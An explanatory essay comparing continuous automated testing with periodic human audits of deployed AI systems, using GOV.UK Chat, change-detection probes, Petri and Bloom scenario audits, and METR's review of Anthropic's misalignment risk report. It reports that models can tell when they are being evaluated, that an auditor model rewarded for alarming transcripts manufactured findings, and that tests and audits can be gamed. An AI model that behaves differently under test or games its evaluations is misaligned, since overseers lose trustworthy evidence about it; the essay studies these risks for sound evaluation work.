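# Evaluating AI systems after deployment: continuous automated testing and periodic human audits

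## What changes after an AI system is deployed, and two ways of checking it

Post-deployment evaluation means checking how an AI product behaves once people are using it. Developers commonly test a product before release, but the product, its users and the facts they ask about keep changing afterwards. Organisations have two broad ways of checking it. In continuous automated testing, software runs the tests and grades the results, on a short schedule, whenever the product changes, or on the requests users send. In a periodic human audit, people examine the product at intervals, choose what to inspect, weigh the evidence and report their conclusions.

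Continuous automated tests and periodic human audits both examine the deployed system, which is the whole product in use, including the model, its instructions, filters, routing and tools, and the software that serves it.

### The parts of one assistant

GOV.UK Chat, a fairly ordinary deployed system, is a chatbot in the British government's phone app. It answers questions on topics such as tax, benefits and driving, using guidance from the government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built it, released it to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026, and announced it on 14 May in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Before that, GDS ran two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the main result as 90% accuracy, up from 76% at the earliest benchmark.

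That figure is for a chain of components, which GDS describes in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and in a public record from October 2025, *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*. When a user types a question, software rejects it if it contains anything that looks like an email address, phone number or card number. A language model then sorts the question by intent, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that government guidance can answer, and the category determines the kind of response. For an answerable question, a search component retrieves relevant passages from a database of government pages. The model receives those passages with the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) and drafts an answer. The system also has two layers of guardrails, or filters. The first blocks unsuitable questions, and the second uses another language model to check the draft's tone and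 quality and whether it strays into giving advice.

### What can change after release

The operator makes many changes on purpose. GDS designed the system so that it could swap in newer models, and expects to keep doing so. After the web pilot, it enabled the assistant to ask a clarifying question when a user's question was ambiguous. It is considering showing answers while the model is still writing them, which would mean redesigning some of the guardrails, and it plans to add new tools. Instructions are even easier to change because they are only text. In April 2026, Anthropic, whose Claude models GDS uses, added a line to the instructions for its programming assistant, Claude Code, asking for shorter replies. It removed the line four days later because it had hurt coding quality, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

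Other changes come from suppliers. GDS's assistant calls one of Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's servers, and in the 2025 app pilot GDS pinned the version by using an identifier that includes a date. Pinning does not protect a customer from changes or errors in how the model is run. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, each with its own optimisations. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that in August 2025 began sending some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse.

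Some changes happen without an engineer doing anything. The search database behind GOV.UK Chat holds about 100,000 government pages and changes daily, because the publishing software sends it the new text whenever a department publishes or edits a page. The users change as well. GDS recruited people for its first pilot, but anyone with the app can now ask a question, and their questions very likely follow tax deadlines and new benefit rules. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adds that people adjust their behaviour in response to a system's outputs, and that new or unintended uses can appear after release. Drift is the general term for gradual change in the system, its users or its surroundings that makes earlier measurements less representative.

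### How a true result becomes false

An accuracy score is an average over a particular mix of questions, so a change in the mix is enough to change the score. Take an assistant (the numbers are invented) that answers 95% of tax questions correctly and 70% of benefits questions. If tax makes up 80% of the questions and benefits the other 20%, overall accuracy is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

Now suppose a new benefit comes in, and benefits questions rise to 60% of the total. The same assistant, with the same accuracy on each topic, scores

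0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%.

Nobody has touched the model, or anything else. The release-day figure was correct, and it no longer describes what users get.

This is drift, but it is not a regression. A regression is a change that makes a deployed system worse at something it did acceptably before, and in the example the assistant is as good at each topic as it was. A system can also regress without drift. With the original mix of questions, suppose accuracy on benefits questions falls from 70% to 60% while accuracy on tax questions rises from 95% to 97.5%. The average is still 90%, so anyone who watches only the average will miss a regression that matters a good deal to people asking about benefits.

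A changed document can break an answer even when each component works as it did on release day. Suppose a department moves the income limit from its childcare page to a separate page. The search component still finds the childcare page and the model still summarises it faithfully, but the answer now leaves out the income limit. Components also interact. For example, Anthropic adjusts Claude Code for each new model before release because it finds that every model behaves slightly differently.

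Language models can give different answers to the same question on different occasions. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason why testing before release is not enough, in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST. This variation also means that a single wrong answer is weak evidence that a system has become worse, since it might have given the same answer on release day.

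Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want auditors to attach explicit assumptions to each finding, and to treat the finding as lapsed when a key assumption fails. For GOV.UK Chat's 90%, the assumptions would include the model version, the text of the system prompt, the state of the page database and the mix of questions. A result may well survive changes to these, but confirming that requires checking again. GDS did so in the weeks after the soft launch and saw the same level of performance as in its most recent pilot.

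### What each method works with

Automated testing draws on two kinds of material. The first is a test suite, a stored set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. GDS keeps its tools for this in a code repository, *govuk-chat-evaluation*. A typical task there takes a file of user inputs and expected outputs, runs the inputs through a component of the assistant, and compares the actual outputs with the expected ones. The router's expected output is a category label, so a program can check for a match. For a full answer, the team has an "ideal answer" to compare against. Because two correct answers may share few words, GDS uses an automated grader, a program that decides whether an output passes. The grader is itself a language model, as is often the case.

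The second kind of material is live traffic, the requests users send to a deployed system and the responses it gives. GDS stores questions and answers for 12 months, and its live monitoring flags possible safety and quality problems for staff to review. Live traffic shows what users are currently asking, which a stored file cannot. However, a grader has to judge each response without an ideal answer to compare it with.

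Auditors can use both kinds of material. For the web pilot, GDS reviewers scored 419 conversations and 1,084 pairs of questions and answers. An auditor with enough access can also read company records and interview staff. Audits differ from automated tests in that the auditor can choose what to examine along the way. If the first fifty conversations suggest that the assistant mishandles questions from carers, the auditor can spend the afternoon on those questions, while the assistant would keep passing a test suite that doesn't include any.

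"Audit" has no settled meaning in this literature. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for work by outsiders who have deep access to non-public information. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, says a company can audit itself if the unit doing the work has enough power and independence, but suggests calling a product team's check on its own product "evaluation" or "assurance" instead. He also says audits can be continuous. At NIST's 2025 workshops on monitoring, which had over 250 participants, one participant asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" and another asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

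### Three separate choices

Automated testing and human audits are easier to understand when each is separated into three decisions: how often to check, who judges the results, and who runs the check. "Automated testing" usually suggests a company's own software running around the clock, while "audit" suggests outside experts who visit once a year. Rao and colleagues list the three decisions as separate open questions, asking what cadence is right, how to balance automated with human-validated monitoring, and who is responsible for doing it. Each decision can be made independently of the others, so two options for each give eight combinations.

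| How often | Who judges | Who runs the check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the time | Software | The company | A grader scores a sample of live traffic every hour |
| All the time | Software | An outsider | MarginLab tests Claude Code daily |
| All the time | People | The company | Staff read a random sample of the previous day's conversations each morning |
| All the time | People | An outsider | Users report bad answers as they meet them |
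| At intervals | Software | The company | A team runs its test suite once a quarter |
| At intervals | Software | An outsider | A consumer group puts the same 500 questions to several banks' chatbots each year, and a program marks the answers |
| At intervals | People | The company | GDS reviewers score conversations from a pilot |
| At intervals | People | An outsider | An auditing firm examines the product once a year |

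The first and last rows describe familiar arrangements, but several of the others also exist in practice. MarginLab, which has no affiliation with any model provider, set up its tracker after Anthropic's 2025 postmortem. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, the tracker runs the current release of Claude Code every day on a selection of software-engineering tasks and looks for statistically significant drops. An outsider can do this because the test needs only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Users have the same access, and Vadlamani and colleagues count them among the auditors of AI systems because they come across failures in everyday use that nobody thought to test for. Users therefore provide continuous checking by human judgement, even if no one has organised it.

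Daily review by staff combines human judgement with frequent checks, and it is the combination people most often overlook. A company with 20,000 conversations a day cannot read them all, but two reviewers could read 100 between them in a morning. Their review would be nearly as frequent as an automated test, but it would cover only a very small sample.

The two-way splits are a simplification. A check can be triggered by an event, such as a new model version or a serious complaint, so that it is neither continuous nor scheduled. Software and people can share the judging, as when GDS's monitoring flags a conversation and a member of staff decides whether anything is wrong. A company can also pay an outside firm to run the check, which leaves some doubt about how independent the firm is.

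When interpreting evidence about the two methods, it is important to separate how often a check runs, whether software or people do it, and whether the evaluators are independent of the company. If a daily automated test catches a fault months before an annual audit would have, the reason may be that the test ran daily rather than that it was automated, and staff reading a daily sample might also have caught the fault. If an outside audit finds a problem that the company's own tests missed, the reason could be that people were judging, or that those people had no stake in the product.

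### What to compare

In practice, the methods differ on six questions. One is speed, measured by detection delay, the time between the start of a regression and somebody recognising it. How often anyone checks limits how short this delay can be, but an hourly test of tax questions will never detect a fault in the answers about driving licences. Coverage is therefore a separate question, concerning which parts of the system, which users and which kinds of failure a method reaches.

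Reliability is about whether the verdicts are correct. An automated grader or a tired reviewer can pass a bad answer, or raise a false alarm when nothing has changed. Test questions also go out of date. If the ideal answer quotes last year's tax threshold, the grader will mark a correct reply wrong. A question that has entered a model's training data may measure memory instead of skill. A company that knows what a test contains can also game it by tuning its product to that test, so it matters who writes the questions and who sees them beforehand.

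Cost limits both methods, but it grows differently for each. A test suite takes skilled work to build and maintain, but the main expense of each additional run is computing time. The cost of human review per conversation stays roughly the same over time, so auditing twice as often costs nearly twice as much.

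## How continuous automated testing works

Suppose the team behind an assistant like GOV.UK Chat wants to add a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers, like one Anthropic had to withdraw from Claude Code. Automated tests may let the team catch such a mistake before users do, or at least soon afterwards.

### One test run from start to finish

The software that stores the team's code can launch the tests whenever somebody submits a change. The tests can also run when the supplier releases a new model version, or on a schedule, such as at two every morning. Scheduled runs are meant to catch changes that leave no trace in the team's own records. For example, if a supplier reconfigures its servers, nothing happens on the customer's side to trigger a test.

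A test run sends inputs to the whole assistant or to one component, often repeating each input several times because answers vary. It stores every output with the time, the model's identifier and the prompt version, so that someone can later work out what was different about a run with poor results.

Testers grade each reply with the simplest adequate check. A program can confirm that a reply is valid JSON (a strict format that other software can read) or run generated code to see whether it works. Free text usually goes to an automated grader, which makes errors of its own.

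The scores then need a standard to be compared with. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that the customer write down its requirements in advance as a "production contract", with a separate threshold for each kind of risk. In the paper's example, a code-writing assistant must pass more than 95% of tests on database code, follow the required data format every time and commit no security violations. A "compatibility gate" blocks any update that misses a threshold, even if its average score is high.

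For the shorter-answers edit, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Questions | Minimum | Current version | With the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 on tax | 93% | 95% | 97% | Pass |
| 200 on benefits | 85% | 88% | 82% | Blocked |
| 100 that the assistant should decline | 100% | 100% | 100% | Pass |

Overall accuracy drops by only one point, from 93.5% to 92.5%, which a busy team might accept. The edit fails because of its benefits score, with 12 more wrong answers out of 200. That increase could be partly chance, so a sensible team would rerun the category before debating the result.

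It helps to compare a new version's scores with both a fixed minimum and the current version's scores. With only a minimum, a drop in tax accuracy from 95% to 93% could go unnoticed if both scores were above it. Small losses could also add up over several releases if each release were compared only with the one before, since the two scores would be almost the same.

If an edit fails the gate before release, it doesn't go out. If a test fails after release, an alert goes to the on-call engineer, who needs a stored copy of the previous version and the authority to restore it. Restoring a prompt takes minutes. If the supplier made the change, the customer may have nothing to restore. Chishti and colleagues suggest adapting the prompt, revising the workflow or switching to a fallback, and then testing again. Their gate works only if the customer can choose whether to accept the update. When a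 supplier alters a model without changing its name, the new behaviour reaches users before any test runs, so the gate can only alert the customer to the change.

Chishti and colleagues tried the scheme on a small scale, with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times and collecting the outputs by hand. Database and authentication code stayed fairly stable across models, but structured data did not. Some models added explanations when the prompt asked for code only, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed a test the next day, which they took as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change. That may be right, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance is also a good explanation. They acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition.

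### Canary releases and side-by-side runs

No test suite covers everything users will ask, so a team can also release a change in steps. In a canary release, a small random share of users, perhaps 1%, gets the new version while everyone else keeps the old one. Software compares the two groups on signals such as errors, complaints and requests for a human. If the new version does no worse, the team raises the share to 10%, then 50%, then 100%. Otherwise, the team returns the first group to the old version.

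Because both groups use the assistant at the same time, comparing them is more reliable than comparing this week with last week. If a new benefit starts on Monday and the questions get harder, the change affects both groups. However, rare faults can take a long time to appear in a small canary. If an assistant has 20,000 conversations a day, a 1% canary gets about 200 of them, so a fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about once every 50 days. The canary users also receive any bad answers the new version gives.

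In a side-by-side run, the software sends each request to both the old and new versions, shows the user only the old version's answer and stores the new one for comparison. This roughly doubles computing costs during the run. The software must also prevent both versions from using tools to take the same action, such as issuing a refund. Long conversations are harder to compare because the user's next message responds to the old version's answer.

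With pairs of outputs in hand, a team can calculate how often the versions disagree. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for judging deployed language-model systems, sort each response into an outcome such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. They then define

D = Pr[old outcome differs from new outcome],

the probability that a request gets a different outcome from the two versions. Say the old version answers 900 of 1,000 test requests and declines 100, and the new version does exactly the same. The totals suggest that nothing has changed. But if the new version declines 30 requests that the old one answered, and answers 30 that the old one declined, then D = 60/1,000 = 6%, and the team has 60 specific requests to read.

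Abbas and colleagues point out that a D above zero is not in itself a failure, because the new outcomes may be better. D also misses changes in content. If both versions answer a question about an income limit and only the new one gets the figure wrong, D counts the pair as agreement, so the team still has to score correctness separately. Randomness also inflates D. Running the old version twice on the same requests shows how often its outcomes differ between runs, and a D of 6% means much less if that rate is 5%.

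### Fixed test suites

The most familiar source of inputs is the test suite. It produces a score for each category, and because the questions and grading rule stay the same, scores from different dates are directly comparable. MarginLab's daily tracker works this way. Chishti and colleagues cite older research in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. They present this as a change without a new version, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, say that the original researchers were comparing explicitly different versions. The result is therefore better evidence that a fixed suite can expose a large change than that the change was secret.

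A fixed test suite detects only the kinds of failure its writers had in mind. Conventional software testing has established ways to measure how much of a program the tests exercise, but Chishti and colleagues know of no equivalent for prompts in ordinary language. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on both a permanent test set, for comparison with past results, and a fresh one that reflects how requests have changed.

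The cost of running a broad suite frequently also adds up. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day on a general benchmark and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Scenarios written by another model

A team can have one language model write test situations for another instead of storing questions. Anthropic released an open-source tool for this, Petri, in October 2025, and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri is now in its third version, and Anthropic has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation.

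Each test starts with a "seed", a short instruction describing a situation. One built-in seed concerns flattery towards a user in a manic episode. An "auditor" model uses the seed to invent a user and write a system prompt, then talks to the target model for up to 30 turns. It makes up the results of any tools the target calls, and it can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions and cites the messages behind each score. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, running the full set of more than 170 seeds typically takes a few hours. The full set is therefore better suited to testing a new model version than to hourly checks.

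Bloom, a companion to the exploratory tool Petri, measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). It starts from a description of the behaviour, such as self-preservation. One model interprets the description, another writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, a third acts them out with the target, and a judge scores the transcripts. The main output is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. To check the tool, the researchers gave models secret instructions to show ten odd traits, and Bloom separated the altered models from the originals on nine. The exception was self-promotion, which the unaltered model showed about as often.

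Regression testing is difficult because the test can change as well as the product. By default, Petri's auditor improvises the user, the data and the surrounding software on every run, and *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* names this as a reason why repeats of the same scenario are hard to compare. Bloom's totals were fairly stable over repeated runs, but Gupta and colleagues found that they could shift substantially depending on which model acted out the scenarios. On one trait, the measured gap between altered and unaltered models was about one point with GPT-5 in that role and about six with other models. A team that upgrades its auditor or judge may therefore see the score change when the product hasn't. The team has to keep those models fixed or retest the old product with the new ones.

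The other weakness is that invented situations can look artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before the target sees them. Together with rewritten seeds, this cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. However, the opportunities to misbehave became so much subtler that some models did not notice them, and a model may score better only for that reason.

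A more direct way to make tests realistic is to borrow from real products. When Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code, their measure of how well test transcripts pass for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Dish, an add-on to Petri 3.0, runs the target inside its actual production software, such as Claude Code with its own prompt and tools (Meridian Labs, *Petri Dish*). This is arguably the most important of the updates for post-deployment work, because it tests something close to the deployed system rather than a model in an invented product, as ordinary Petri does. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the auditor picks up a real, public coding session partway through and continues it for several turns.

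Auditor models can also learn to manufacture alarming findings, as one did when Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded it for transcripts that looked concerning. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations, and kept false positives low by including targets with nothing to find. Trained this way, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the larger Opus 4.6 as an auditor, which should make frequent runs cheaper.

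### Samples of live traffic

Automated testing can use real requests instead of invented ones. Software samples perhaps 1% of conversations, removes personal details and passes each conversation to a grader. This produces an estimated failure rate and a list of conversations for staff to read. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this general kind of monitoring, applied to the company's internal use of its models, alongside fixed tests for known risks and adversarial audits.

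Some useful signals don't need a grader. Abbas and colleagues recommend reporting how often users retry a request and how often the system passes one to a person. A sudden rise in either is worth investigating, although the cause may lie outside the system, such as a confusing letter from the tax office.

Any score measured on live traffic can fall either because the system got worse (regression) or because users' requests changed (drift). Running one stored sample of traffic through the old and new versions separates the two, but that sample is a fixed test suite and becomes outdated. Live traffic also includes only the questions people choose to ask. If users stop asking about pensions because the assistant answers those questions badly, its failure rate will fall even though it hasn't improved.

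### Probes that show only that something changed

The cheapest tests look for changes in a model without measuring its quality. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, and check whether the model's probabilities for that token have changed.

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token it could produce, and the software then picks one. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. These values can change even when the text stays the same. If a model gave "Hello" a 62% chance last week and gives it 55% today, the user will probably see "Hello" both times.

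The difficulty is that the numbers wobble even when nobody has touched the model. Providers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also land on different chips. A check for exact equality would therefore raise false alarms constantly, and the method compares averages instead. It collects N responses at one time and N at another. For each token i among the n tokens that appear in any response, it takes the average log probability in the first group, aᵢ, and in the second, bᵢ. (Each response lists only the top few tokens, so a missing one gets the lowest value in that response.) The test statistic is the average gap:

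S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n.

If the averages for three tokens change from −0.2, −2.0 and −4.0 to −0.3, −1.7 and −4.2, then S = (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2)/3 = 0.2.

To judge whether 0.2 is large, the method pools all 2N responses, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of N and recalculates S. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, so the original S should be typical of the values from the random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the original, and a very small p-value suggests that the model has changed.

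Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered copies of five small open models. They measured accuracy as the chance that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing. The probe reached 0.915, against 0.878 for a set of algebra questions and 0.670 for a method that compares whole outputs. The first two margins of error overlap, so the probe's overall lead over the algebra questions is uncertain. The probe was clearly better at catching very small changes, down to a single step of further training, though all the methods had trouble detecting a light form of retraining called LoRA. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with the probe, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the method that compares whole outputs.

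They then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where one provider serves one model) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Software compared each run of 24 hourly responses with the previous 24 and reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. It flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints triggered an alert.

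No one confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. In June and July 2025, the researchers had asked some providers about earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The strict rule makes it unlikely that many of the 37 were noise, but what changed in each case is mostly unknown.

The method also needs a little cooperation from the provider. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A provider could also refuse one-token requests, or recognise the probe and return a stored reply.

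Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues describe a second method, which needs only the text, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (February 2026). They look for "border inputs", prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, to zero, so that it should always pick the most likely one. On a border input, though, tiny numerical differences decide which token is picked, so the reply varies. Even a slight change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the replies stops appearing. To find border inputs, they send random one-token prompts three times each and keep any that give more than one reply. They found at least one on more than 70% of 131 endpoints.

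This method costs about $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices, roughly a thirtieth of the cost of the closest text-only alternative with similar accuracy. Log-probability tracking is cheaper where it is available. In daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days, the method found eight lasting changes. One matched a public record that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

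Neither probe can show whether a change made the model worse. The replacement Mistral model may well have been better at most tasks and still have broken a customer's carefully tuned prompt. At the provider Chutes, log-probability tracking flagged a change in which the tokens looked different but the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. A reply to "x" also doesn't show how well a model answers questions about tax or benefits. The researchers behind log-probability tracking suggest running it every hour, which costs a few cents a year, and starting the expensive tests that can measure whether the answers got worse when it raises an alert.

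## How a periodic human audit works

Automated tests apply questions and thresholds chosen in advance. Auditors can ask whether those were the right ones, and they can examine the company as well as its product. An outside firm's full audit of an assistant like GOV.UK Chat would have about nine stages, from agreeing the scope to checking months later whether problems were fixed, though real audits often skip or merge some of them.

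### Scope, standard and access

The firm and the operator first agree on the scope (what the auditors will examine) and the standard they will apply. Auditors can check whether the assistant keeps to the operator's policy of never giving personal tax advice, but "Is the assistant safe?" is too vague. A standard can also come from a law, an industry code or a claim the operator has made in public.

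Here auditors can determine whether the company's own standard makes sense, which scores measured against that standard can't show. The release gate in the shorter-answers example required a score of 85% on benefits questions. If the team chose 85% only because the current version scored 88%, passing the gate is weak evidence that a new version is good enough.

Brundage and colleagues want an audit to cover the whole organisation, including how it uses AI internally and how it makes safety decisions. They warn of "abstraction errors", which are wrong conclusions that come from treating one part as if it were the whole. For example, an auditor who looks only at a filter might find that it works perfectly without learning that staff switch it off for some customers.

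Auditors may not yet have a good standard for the most serious risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that AI companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks outside auditing is valuable but worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" as if the science were more advanced than it is.

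The auditors then need access to information about the company and its models. Brundage and colleagues list model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff interviews, with the level of access proportional to the audit's scope. For trade secrets, they suggest letting a few members of the audit team read material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise what the company can't share directly.

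It also matters who picks the material. If the company chooses the files, the auditors can report only on whether those files are in order. They can judge the rest much better if they can name any week in the past year and ask for everything from that week.

### Documents, people and tests

In the document review, auditors read change logs, incident reports, complaints and meeting minutes. From these they can establish what the company knew, when it knew it and what it did next. For example, a chart of daily scores might show that answers about benefits got worse in March and recovered in April. In the records, auditors might find that an alert went out on the first day and nobody opened it for 19 days. This fault in the company will probably delay its response to the next regression too.

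Auditors interview staff next, or at the same time. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who works on ethics in mathematics, argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents. Whoever writes a document decides what to leave out, whereas in an interview auditors can ask follow-up questions. An engineer can explain that the team lowered a threshold the night before a launch, or that everyone on call mutes a certain alert because it goes off so often. Interviews can also reveal whether staff understand the safety policy and feel able to delay a release.

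Interviews can be unreliable because people misremember, and employees may be careful about what they say if a manager is in the room. Auditors therefore do better to interview people separately and compare their accounts with the records. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, drew on internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. "Sabotage" here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative.

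The auditors then repeat some of the company's tests, which can mean two things. They can send the same questions to the assistant again to see whether the score is repeatable, or they can re-grade stored answers to see whether the original verdicts were right. A small random sample is enough to expose common errors. Suppose the company has 10,000 stored verdicts, of which 5% are wrong, and the auditors re-grade 60. The chance that their sample contains no wrong verdict is

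0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%,

so they will almost certainly find at least one. If only 1% of the verdicts are wrong, the chance of finding none is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, and a clean sample is weak evidence against errors that rare.

Re-grading also can't reveal results that never reached the file. A team could run a test five times and keep only the best run, and every verdict in the file would still be correct. Auditors can detect this only by comparing the stored results with the logs of the computers that ran the tests.

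Finally, auditors write their own tests. If the files contain many complaints from carers, the auditors might write 50 questions that carers could ask. The company can't have tuned its product to these questions because it hasn't seen them.

When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, it drew partly on its own estimates of the model's "time horizon" on software tasks. A time horizon is roughly how long a task can take a human before the model fails half the time. METR had not collected these figures for the review, so they informed its general view of the model more than they tested any particular claim. METR also received non-public evidence, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. In its executive summary, METR criticised some of the report's reasoning. It also worried that Anthropic's results were weakened by evaluation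 awareness, the model's ability to tell that it was being tested, which a good score would not reveal.

### Correction, report and follow-up

Before the report is published, the company reads a draft and points out factual errors. This is reasonable, since auditors may have misread a log or tested a version the company had already withdrawn. But the company can also use this review to press for gentler wording. Brundage and colleagues want a structured opportunity to correct facts, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions. One simple safeguard is to publish a list of the changes made to the draft.

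The report should, in their view, have a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The board, the executives and sometimes a regulator get the full report, while the public may get a summary or a redacted version. Unlike a score, a report can identify the cause of a failure and the team that has to fix it.

In the follow-up, auditors check what the company did about their recommendations. A later test score may show that answers to carers have improved, but someone has to look at the repair to tell whether the team fixed the search component or just added the auditors' 50 questions to the instructions.

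Sometimes the material under audit changes during the audit. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then wrote an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. It published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences, and promised a further update if the final public version contained changes that affected its opinion. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) argues for assessing a company periodically rather than assessing each model once at release.

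### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can follow the same stages but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. The levels range from AAL-1, an audit of a system within a fixed period, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

| Level | Access and method | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Status |
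|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company | Faults in the particular system they examine | Problems elsewhere in the company, and evidence it leaves out | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements | Risks across the company, and statements that its records contradict | Careful concealment | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
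| AAL-3 | Auditors examine the full range of systems and processes and take fewer assumptions for granted | Problems that depend on several parts of the company together | Some deception, since only AAL-4 rules it out | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors verify continuously and do not depend on the company's honesty | Any deception large enough to matter | Dangers that neither side knows how to measure | Not yet feasible |

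The top levels are not yet achievable because they require auditors to rule out deception. Auditors would have to confirm that the model they examined is the one serving users and that the company has no secret training run elsewhere, which would mean accounting for the company's chips as well as its paperwork. Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to make this possible.

Even AAL-4 protects only against a company that hides what it knows. A company may sincerely believe its model is safe, give the auditors every file, and still be wrong. This limitation matters a good deal for Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

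### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The claim under review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings was low for its models as of 15 July. It had called the risk very low in its previous report.

Anthropic's argument rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably couldn't do much harm unnoticed. Another is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic also claims that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment, and that it has thought of the ways things could go wrong. It lists weaknesses in the argument too, including the possibility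 that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. In terms of the nine stages, it was essentially a document review.

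Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence. If they are right, the reassurance depends mostly on the claim about covert capabilities, and it will weaken as models improve, even if the models' goals stay the same.

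The access was narrow, but it affected the findings. The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could not have reached that conclusion from the public report alone.

The reviewers were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. This is an unusually frank admission, and it limits how much their agreement should reassure anyone. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk is low (all the numbers here are invented). If reviewers would answer "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low, and 70% of the time when it is higher, then hearing "low" raises the reader's confidence to

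(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 84%.

If the reviewers would mistakenly answer "low" only 20% of the time when the risk is higher, a "low" verdict would raise the probability that the risk is low to about 95%. The strength of a "low" verdict as evidence depends heavily on how likely the reviewers were to detect a higher risk.

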